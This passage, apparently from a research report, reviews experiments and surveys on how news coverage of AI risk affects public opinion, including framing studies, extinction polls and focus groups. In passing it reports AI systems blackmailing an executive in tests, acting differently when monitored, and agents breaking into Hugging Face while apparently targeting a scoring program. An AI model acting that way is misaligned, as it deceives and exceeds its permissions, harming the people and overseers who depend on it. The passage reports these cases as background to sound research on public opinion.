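Bingaman and colleagues also showed people different pictures, which made no reliable difference by themselves but seemed to strengthen a matching text. Average support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri to 2.22 among those who saw the frightening one with villains from the Terminator and Avengers films. An editor who illustrates a story about safety testing with a Terminator may therefore add to the effect of the words. However, the experiment had 16 combinations of text and picture, so the gap between the highest and lowest averages is partly due to chance.

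An earlier study, *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), found even smaller effects, despite using a whole article. In it, 176 students each read one of four versions of a New York Times article about gadgets that recognise emotions. One version emphasised the benefits, one the dangers to privacy, one both, and the fourth had only the introduction. Which version they read made no reliable difference to how safe they thought AI was, or to whether they worried that it could threaten humanity's existence. The one exception was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic.

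That exception may well be luck, since Obozintsev ran about three dozen tests and one or two would be expected to look significant if the articles had no effect. The lack of other effects isn't very informative either. With about 44 students per version, the experiment would usually have missed an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found, and it didn't check whether the students had read the article. When Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard about AI, many in every group wrote about robots taking over or the Terminator films, and an article about mood-sensing gadgets was unlikely to outweigh those associations.

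A larger American experiment in May 2024 suggests that the early texts were too short or too mild. About 3,000 people read a definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of roughly 400 words. One version of the article promised better health care, safer streets and more personal teaching. The other covered the same topics but warned of errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance.

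The critical article moved opinion two or three times as far as the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, it lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, while the hopeful article raised them by 0.40. The critical article reduced support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, while the hopeful one increased it by 0.24. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points after the critical article but didn't change after the hopeful one. The critical article also slightly lowered people's trust in science generally.

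The comparisons with the control group may be off because the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The final sample had 829 people in the hopeful group, 877 in the critical group and 1,330 in the control group. If the three groups started out equal in size, the survey lost at least a third of the people who were given an article, and those who remained were probably more attentive than the control group. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same cutoff applied to both groups. Their expectations differed by 1.2 points, which is large for a single article.

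In the Focus Online experiments, by contrast, news stories hardly changed attitudes. The difference may arise because each Focus Online story reported a fact, while the mock articles were one-sided arguments covering five areas of life. The two mock articles also made different claims, so the 1.2 points include the effect of information as well as framing.

#### Trust in a medical chatbot

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments conducted in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read a short article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The researchers adapted the article from Medical Tribune, a newspaper for doctors, to stress either progress or risks, such as harm and unclear accountability. They also described the chatbot in human terms (warm and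 empathetic), machine terms (precise and objective) or neither.

The progress version increased trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the risk version, but only when the article described the chatbot in neither human nor machine terms. The published coefficients imply that this advantage almost disappeared when the article used human terms (0.03 points) or machine terms (minus 0.05). Machine terms raised trust by 0.48 points when the article was about risks but had no effect when it was about progress. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that words like "precise" reassured people who had just read about dangers.

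Nobody in this experiment read an unframed article, so the results can't show whether stories about progress raise trust or stories about risk lower it.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, adapted from the newspaper taz, and then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The article's angle had no direct effect on how they rated the chatbot. People who read the progress version felt slightly less fear, which was associated with a tiny gain in trust of about 0.05 points. The change of subject may explain the weak result, since a story about labour shortages gives readers little basis for judging whether a chatbot is right about brain implants. A few minutes of using AI may also outweigh anything in the article, which would be important for business readers because many of them use AI daily.

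### Human-like wording

Critics of anthropomorphic language assume that reading that a model "thinks" leaves people with different beliefs than reading that it "processes". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 American adults who had no background in computer science. Between January and May 2026, each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of text, then answered more questions.

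Four of the five reading packets held explainers that took no side on AI. Two were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two were about the recommendation systems that Netflix and Amazon use. The researchers took published texts, including an MIT Technology Review feature and an OpenAI press release, and edited them into human-like and plain versions. They changed the verbs and whether a sentence presented the system as acting by itself or as a tool people use. For example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, while in the plain version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

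Participants took a short quiz after each text. Hou and colleagues excluded the 85 of 900 people who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, so those who remained had almost certainly read the material.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues looked at 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it and how much safety testing can achieve. When they analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

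#### What a Bayes factor means

An ordinary significance test can't show that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be under two explanations. They report a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of no effect on views about losing control. This means their results were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of roughly the size the researchers were looking for. By convention, a factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence and anything above 10 is strong. All 12 results in favour of no effect were moderate.

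The researchers were looking for an effect of around half a point on the five-point scales, and the answer depends on that size. They also ran the analysis for effects half as large. For language models alone, the number of outcomes that favoured no effect then fell from seven to two, and the other 11 were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that human-like wording doesn't have a large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

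The German finding that "precise" and "objective" raise trust doesn't contradict this. Those words are praise and gave readers information about the product, whereas Hou and colleagues tried to keep the meaning the same in both versions. Their texts were also long and mostly calm. A phrase such as "isn't afraid to use it" in the opening sentence of a news story makes up much more of what a hurried reader sees, so it may have more effect.

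### Articles about catastrophic risk

The fifth packet contained excerpts from three texts about the dangers of AI: a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on its blackmail tests. Hou and colleagues included it to check whether an hour or less of reading could change anyone's views at all.

People's average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of about 37.

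These Bayes factors make the changes sound bigger than they were. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The factor of 147,000 means that opinion almost certainly moved, but only by 0.40 points, a tenth of the width of the scale. The odds that the packet reduced confidence in testing also depend on how plausible that effect seemed beforehand, so a factor of 37 doesn't by itself make them 37 to one. Someone who had given the effect a one in ten chance should now give it about four in five.

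This part of the design was weaker than the comparison of wording. Only 97 people read the risk packet, and Hou and colleagues compared them only with their own earlier answers, not with people who read a text on the same subject without the alarming content. On three of the five topics, including loss of control and safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after the reading. For example, they first asked how far testing can eliminate flaws, and later how far it can prevent unexpected outcomes. A fall in the average could therefore be due to harder questions.

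The published averages allow a rough check because readers of the other four packets answered the same questions in the same order. The table shows each group's average change on five-point scales.

| Change after reading | Risk packet | Language models, human-like | Language models, plain | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
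| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| Worry about losing control | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Confidence in testing rose in all four other groups, so the change of questions doesn't explain why it fell among people who read about catastrophe. Relative to the other groups, it fell by about half a point rather than a third of a point.

The last row is more surprising. Worry about losing control didn't seem to increase among people who read the risk packet, and Hou and colleagues classed the result as inconclusive. But worry fell in every group, probably because the later questions made stronger claims, such as that people may be unable to turn off an advanced system. It fell least among those who read the risk packet, who ended up about 0.2 points more worried than people who read about language models and about 0.6 points more worried than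 people who read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues didn't test this comparison, so it only hints that the packet may have increased worry about losing control.

The experiment can't show which part of the packet was responsible. It might have been Hinton's reputation, the account of a model blackmailing an executive, or the argument as a whole. Human-like wording may also have contributed, since the researchers didn't change the language of the texts. They also report strong evidence that people who read the packet later described a chatbot in more human terms, but the printed Bayes factor for that result is 2.671, which counts as weak on their own scale.

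Some participants who lost confidence in safety testing may have ended up with a more accurate view, because safety tests have serious limits. A change in readers' average answer can't show whether a story misled them, since that depends on what was true.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Many critics of this coverage object less to the fear than to the attention that talk of extinction takes from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and disinformation. They argue that people, newspapers and parliaments can attend to only so much. These critics include Natasha Lennard in The Intercept, the science writer Philip Ball and the editors of Nature, whose 2023 editorial *Big bang, low bar* quotes as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies,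 because regulators preoccupied with future machines may leave today's products alone.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For the argument to hold, such talk has to cause something, such as more hype and investment in AI or a more prominent role for technology executives, which then draws attention away from those harms. Investment did grow alongside the talk, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but they might do so even if nobody mentioned extinction. The two concerns may not compete at all, since rules aimed at present harms could also make a catastrophe less likely.

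#### The test on readers

If stories about existential risk distract readers from AI's present harms, people who have just read about extinction should care less about those harms than people who haven't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

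Participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, five about immediate risks or five about benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years and how serious they would be.

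The table shows how the answers of people who read existential-risk headlines differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column uses their stricter standard, which corrects for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction |
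|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
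| Immediate harms are likely | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harms would be serious | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Immediate harms would be serious | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Headlines about extinction made people take extinction somewhat more seriously, and most of the differences in how seriously they took immediate harms were also positive. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction became more convinced that AI could cause immediate harms. Perhaps a frightening story about one danger makes people more suspicious of AI in general.

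Only one result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten. The larger third experiment found a slight difference in the other direction, and its published p-value implies that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. A simple average of the two experiments gives a drop of about 0.16 points. The article's title therefore slightly overstates the findings, because a distraction effect remains possible, though only a very small one would fit these results.

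In the third experiment, which offers the clearest comparison, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Even those who had just read five headlines about extinction thought so.

The ratings may not be the best test of the critics' argument, which is about choices between risks. Someone can give both bias and extinction eight out of ten without choosing between them. The experiments also included a ranking of risks and a petition for responsible AI development, which come closer to a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their published conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says, more cautiously than the title, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present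 problems".

#### Newsrooms and legislators

Freire and colleagues point out that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. They contrast the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can keep well-documented harms out of view. Editors have to choose between subjects more often than readers do. If a newspaper's only AI reporter spends two weeks on Ellen Marsh's resignation, nobody there may have time to examine mortgage software that wrongly rejects applicants. A legislature can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that pays for research on loss of control can't spend the same money on research into discrimination.

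Existential risk appeared in a little under 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, so newsrooms would free little space for other subjects by dropping all of those articles. Interest in a frightening story might also lead an editor to hire a second AI reporter, who could then write about discrimination.

The same reasoning works less well for governments, where a few warnings can have a large influence. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI was being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. No survey of readers can show whether officials would otherwise have spent that time on biased software or on something unrelated to AI.

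### Which warnings people say would make them act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which messages about AI would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. In October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling.

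Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Unlike a rating scale, this method makes people choose, but it gives only relative scores. One theme has to come last even if all six would lead people to contact their representatives, so the ranking doesn't support the conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme". The survey also didn't measure opinions before and after or track whether anyone signed anything, and people aren't always good judges of what would make them act. With only three messages per theme, one poor message can also pull down the average. A message about an AI therapist did so badly that it accounted for the mental health theme's negative score.

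Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the answer because they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, which explains why they tested campaign slogans rather than news stories. But they take the danger of extinction seriously and say that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. They advise campaigning on jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This is almost the reverse of what the distraction argument would lead one to expect, since people who worry about extinction are proposing to talk about present harms.

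The result may also matter for the business press, because it has covered harm to jobs more often than any other AI harm. If people do respond more to that subject, ordinary articles about layoffs could shape business readers' views of AI more than the occasional article about extinction. But the experiment didn't use either kind of article.

### Panel members and newspaper readers

All these experiments measured what people thought within minutes of a single exposure. They can't show whether the 0.40-point fall in Hou and colleagues' risk group lasted until the next morning, or whether a year of similar articles would produce a larger one. Hou and colleagues raise the possibility that the effects of human-like wording also build up slowly. Outside an experiment, people skip most articles and come across opposing ones. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read both the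 hopeful and the frightening sentence ended up close to those who had read neither.

Obozintsev's students received course credit, but the other participants mostly came from online panels that pay people to answer surveys. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average. Their participants had a median age of 37 and leaned Democratic. The sample's makeup doesn't bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups, but older or more conservative readers might react differently to the same text.

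Careless answers are another problem with paid panels. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of their participants, so they raised the limit to five blocks before analysing the results. Some of those people may have had consistent opinions. But if many were clicking without reading, the effects on attentive readers are probably larger than the published figures.

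The biggest obstacle to applying these findings to the business press is that no experiment tested an article from the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal or Bloomberg. The closest text was probably the New York Times article about Hinton, one of three texts in a packet that 97 people read. The experiments also used explainers from technology companies, an article from a doctors' newspaper, invented news stories and headlines rewritten by ChatGPT.

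In the German experiments, people who knew more about AI, used it more and liked it more also trusted it more, but the angle of the article affected them about as much as it affected anyone else. This is slight evidence that business readers, who may know more about AI than the average panel member, are not harder to influence. However, an investor who reads that a company has cut its safety checks may think first about the share price, and none of these experiments measured that kind of reaction.

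## Surveys and interviews up to August 2026: what people believed and what they understood

Unlike experiments, surveys can track opinion for years among people who choose what they read, but only if pollsters keep asking the same question. Our World in Data points out that comparable data on AI are rare because most surveys are run only once. The few repeated questions suggest that Americans were more uneasy about AI by summer 2026 than in 2021. Fear of extinction, last measured in spring 2026, was no higher than in 2023. There is very little evidence on whether people understood what safety researchers do.

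### Fear of extinction

Since April 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The November 2023 figure below comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the late 2024 figure from MarketingProfs, a marketing site, and both 2025 figures from YouGov (2025).

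| Date of poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not stated | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Chance alone can make two of the smaller polls differ by five or six points. The fall between 2023 and late 2024 and the recovery by spring 2026 are both larger than that, but the last two readings are nearly the same.

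The series gives little support to the idea that three years of coverage steadily made people more afraid of extinction, though it could still reflect bursts of publicity. The first poll came shortly after an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in some AI development, so fear may have been unusually high when the series began. But seven readings are too few to show whether fear rose and fell with the news, and nobody seems to have counted business coverage of AI risk over the same years.

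YouGov checked whether its first result depended on the earlier questions, one of which had mentioned the letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second April poll, it moved the question about the pause after the one about extinction and began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause. It also didn't ask people who thought AI couldn't possibly end the human race how concerned they were. The total was again 46%.

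### General unease

Pew Research Center (2026) asks the milder question of how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 adults surveyed were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase in concern came in the first two years, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising and reached 55%, a majority for the first time.

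Someone who expects to lose a job to AI and someone who expects AI to escape human control would both count as concerned. Jobs probably account for much of the concern, since 71% in the same survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Business outlets have also covered harm to jobs more than any other AI harm, but people can see layoffs and hiring freezes at work without reading about them.

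YouGov (2026) found a faster change in a different measure. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025 and was still 46% in April 2026.

Totals like these can hide changes of mind in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports interviews with the same 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, which could easily be chance. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that their answers kept the same order. Many people must therefore have shifted, or answered carelessly, in ways that cancelled out.

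Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months. Views about something concrete and nearby can evidently change quickly while views about AI as a whole stay the same. The survey can't show why opposition rose, since news stories, building proposals and local campaigns could all have contributed.

The Annenberg panel is less useful on AI safety. Its questions covered AI's impact on 13 areas, including privacy, children's safety and medical research, but not extinction or loss of control. The interviews also ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Pew's survey and YouGov's latest poll were even earlier, so none of these surveys measured the public's reaction to the news.

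### How the wording changes the answer

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Lakshya Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

The table compares those answers with others from 2025 and 2026. It includes YouGov's survey about technology in general, an August 2025 poll that asked people to choose among causes of extinction (YouGov, 2025), and a survey of almost 52,000 Americans commissioned by Anthropic (2026). The figure from Anthropic's survey appears in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

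| What the pollster asked about | Pollster and date | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about a decline of human oversight in decision-making | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 80% |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
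| Fears about AI, including a rogue AI destroying civilisation | Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 27% |
| Up to three most likely causes of human extinction, including AI | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| Top two political issues, including AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

A newspaper could accurately report that almost half of Americans fear AI will end humanity, or that about one in six consider it a leading threat to human survival. The second figure is lower partly because people in that poll had to choose among several threats. Nuclear war came first with 55%, and climate change, pandemics and asteroids also ranked above AI. In Anthropic's survey, job loss came first among people's fears, with 64%, and rogue AI came last.

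Concern is also an ambiguous measure. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance could reasonably be very concerned about it, because the outcome would be so bad. That may explain some of the gap between YouGov's 45% and The Argument's 27%, but probably not all of it, since 44% also told YouGov in April 2023 that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The YouGov and Argument polls had different samples, answer options and surrounding questions, and were three years apart, so it's hard to know which difference mattered most.

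Naming a danger seems to raise concern. In the 2023 poll, 43% of people were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The risk from all causes can't be smaller than the risk from one of them, so many people's answers must have depended on what the question brought to mind.

Some people also give answers that seem to conflict. Android Central (2025) described a Yahoo and YouGov poll from October 2025 in which most Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day, but 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". At least one person in ten must have agreed with both. The two beliefs can be consistent, since AI could help people start a war without being smarter than them. But it seems more likely that many respondents had no settled view and agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

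Changing a question's wording does not always make much difference to the answers. In the second 2023 poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no background information, 61% when the question described the technology leaders' letter and 60% when it also gave the critics' reply. With only about 330 people per version, those differences could be due to chance. The version that described only the letter had received 69% support in the larger poll earlier that month. That 8-point gap between polls was larger than any gap between the three versions, perhaps because the letter was fresher news during the earlier poll or because that poll had asked other questions first.

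#### Believing it and ranking it

In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but didn't rank it as a top issue. Another 2% or so thought the same and did rank it as a top issue, which is roughly 7% of everyone who expected extinction. Allowing for rounding, that is barely higher than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI as a top issue.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. People may also think extinction is a long way off, or that no politician can prevent it. By June 2026, coverage of AI had not put it near the top of voters' agenda, even though agenda-setting is the effect news is best known for.

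### News habits and opinion

If news coverage shapes opinion, people who follow a lot of it should hold different views from people who follow little. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) looked for this difference among the same people who had read the "progress" and "Pandora's box" sentences in March 2020. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn.

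In the first interview, people said what came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". About 13% mentioned dangers, 11% science fiction and 9% benefits. Only 56 people, or 3%, mentioned AI taking over or the world ending.

People who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention benefits and more likely to mention dangers, as one would expect if they had picked up both from the news. Brewer and colleagues examined coverage from the same months and found that 55% of stories presented AI as progress and 33% as a Pandora's box.

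The researchers then compared the two interviews. Among people who started with the same opinion of AI, those who followed technology news almost every day ended up about 0.3 points more favourable, on a five-point scale, than those who rarely followed it. Watching science fiction made no difference by itself. In a more detailed analysis, the link with technology news disappeared among people who rarely watched science fiction or discussed technology, and was stronger among people who did those things more often. This pattern explained less than 1% of the variation in opinion, so it deserves little weight.

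Brewer and colleagues took account of people's first answers, so the result isn't simply due to technology readers having liked AI all along. But people who enjoy gadgets may both read technology news and warm to AI faster for other reasons, such as trying it out. Three survey questions also measure an attitude only roughly, so a habit of reading about technology may partly reflect enthusiasm that the first interview didn't detect. The study covers six months of 2020, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot like ChatGPT and coverage was more favourable than it later became.

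A weak correlation is just as hard to interpret. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, another Annenberg study, used a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025. Participants' media habits and political ideology predicted their views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists or scientists in general. They also thought worse of AI scientists than of the other two groups, mainly because they believed AI research was causing unintended consequences.

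This could mean that the news has little influence on what people think of AI, or that most outlets cover it similarly. If Fox News and the New York Times made their audiences warier of AI by the same amount, a survey comparing the two audiences would find no difference. Climate change is easier to study this way because outlets disagree sharply about it.

#### Readers of business news

None of these surveys separates out readers of business news. Brewer and colleagues asked about technology news, which includes phone reviews as well as the Wall Street Journal's reports on OpenAI. Most national polls would be too small to help even if they asked about particular newspapers. If 5% of YouGov's 1,099 respondents in April 2026 read the Financial Times, the margin of error for those 55 people would be at least 13 points.

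Income is a poor substitute, but it shows that business readers may differ from the average American for reasons unrelated to what they read. In that poll, 44% of people with family incomes of $100,000 or more expected AI's effects on society to be positive, compared with 24% of those with less than $50,000. If a survey found that Financial Times readers were optimistic about AI, researchers would have to rule out income as the reason.

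### Do people know what alignment is?

Fear of AI and knowledge of what alignment researchers do don't always go together. Familiarity with AI doesn't predict worry in any simple way either. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. The two surveys were taken in different years and used different questions, but someone could easily find AI useful, expect it to do the country good and still think it might get out of hand. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center found that AI experts were far more positive than the public about the technology's potential, although both groups worried about lax government oversight.

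Surveys usually measure understanding by asking people to rate their own. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, 62% of Americans said they understood what AI is at least a fair amount, and 55% said the same about the issues surrounding it. Men were more likely than women to say they understood the issues (68% to 44%), a gap that may have as much to do with confidence as with knowledge. A national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) was more specific, asking about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. But hallucinations are mainly a reliability problem, and someone could understand them without ever having heard of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

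No published survey seems to ask people what alignment means, or whether they can recognise an alignment failure. A pollster could easily test recognition by asking people to pick out the alignment failure from three examples. These could be a chatbot that gets a date wrong, a criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam emails, and a model that follows its instructions only when there are signs that it is being monitored. Asking the question before and after a big story would show whether people had learned anything from the coverage.

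The nearest existing question is probably YouGov's, in which 80% of people were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". That phrase could mean loss of control, or equally a bank that lets software reject mortgage applications, so the 80% may not show support for alignment research. When YouGov had an AI system interview people in Britain, 32% brought up misuse and online harms such as fraud and deepfakes, which suggests that "AI safety" may make many people think first of criminals.

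#### What AI professionals say

Even people who work with AI struggle to explain it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* draws on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and a software analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets. One data scientist's relatives knew only that his job had something to do with software. Another participant told her family that she sold data. Many participants disagreed about who was responsible when a system did harm, and they most commonly blamed the data.

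The researchers recruited these people through LinkedIn events, so the interviews aren't direct evidence about the public. They suggest how a warning can lose its purpose as people repeat it. If someone says that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation, others may repeat only that it is coming, which could attract investors instead of regulators. A short headline might plausibly do the same, but the researchers say they didn't measure how frames affect AI's development.

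Strong language can also put professionals off. One participant said of words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". If some business readers react the same way, a frightening headline might deter the managers who most need the details from reading the article.

#### Focus groups on the Hugging Face break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the research firm held with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Most participants had not heard of the break-in at Hugging Face before the session, even though business outlets had been covering it since July.

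In the July groups, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Participants then took catastrophic risks much more seriously, and many were horrified.

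Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, so it had a reason to want a persuasive script. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may not fully explain the result. The summary doesn't say how many people took part. Still, the result fits The Argument's explanation that so few voters rank AI as a top issue because people discount a danger until they see a real case.

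People who left the session more worried about AI may still have misunderstood what the agents were trying to do. Engagious summarised the incident as a model escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception". Six days after the last group met, the outside investigators reported that the agents' main target seemed to be a scoring program rather than people.

The July groups, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, also supported all six policies Engagious described, such as requiring companies to have a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Support for safety rules is therefore poor evidence that people believe the warnings or know what the rules are meant to prevent.

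#### Different expectations

The public and people who build AI view the technology differently, partly because they expect it to do different things. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares survey answers from 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 American adults. Both surveys took place in August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

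The two groups rated what AI could already do about equally, according to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress.

The comparison doesn't measure knowledge, because the answers from Anthropic's staff aren't necessarily correct. They use the most advanced models every day, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may benefit if it succeeds. The published findings cover capabilities and the economy, not alignment, but they suggest another reason why accurate reporting on safety might leave people unmoved. A reader who understands why a model might resist correction, but expects AI to improve slowly, could reasonably decide that the problem can wait.

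## September 2026: what happened to opinion when coverage surged

In September 2026 AI safety suddenly became mainstream news. A few pollsters repeated questions they had asked Americans earlier, which allows a rough before-and-after test of how a surge of coverage affects opinion. General views of AI hardly changed. Liberals were much more worried about extinction than in 2023, but much of that increase probably came before the surge.

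### The resignation and the reaction

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

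Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was more specific than those phrases suggest. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make that decision alone.

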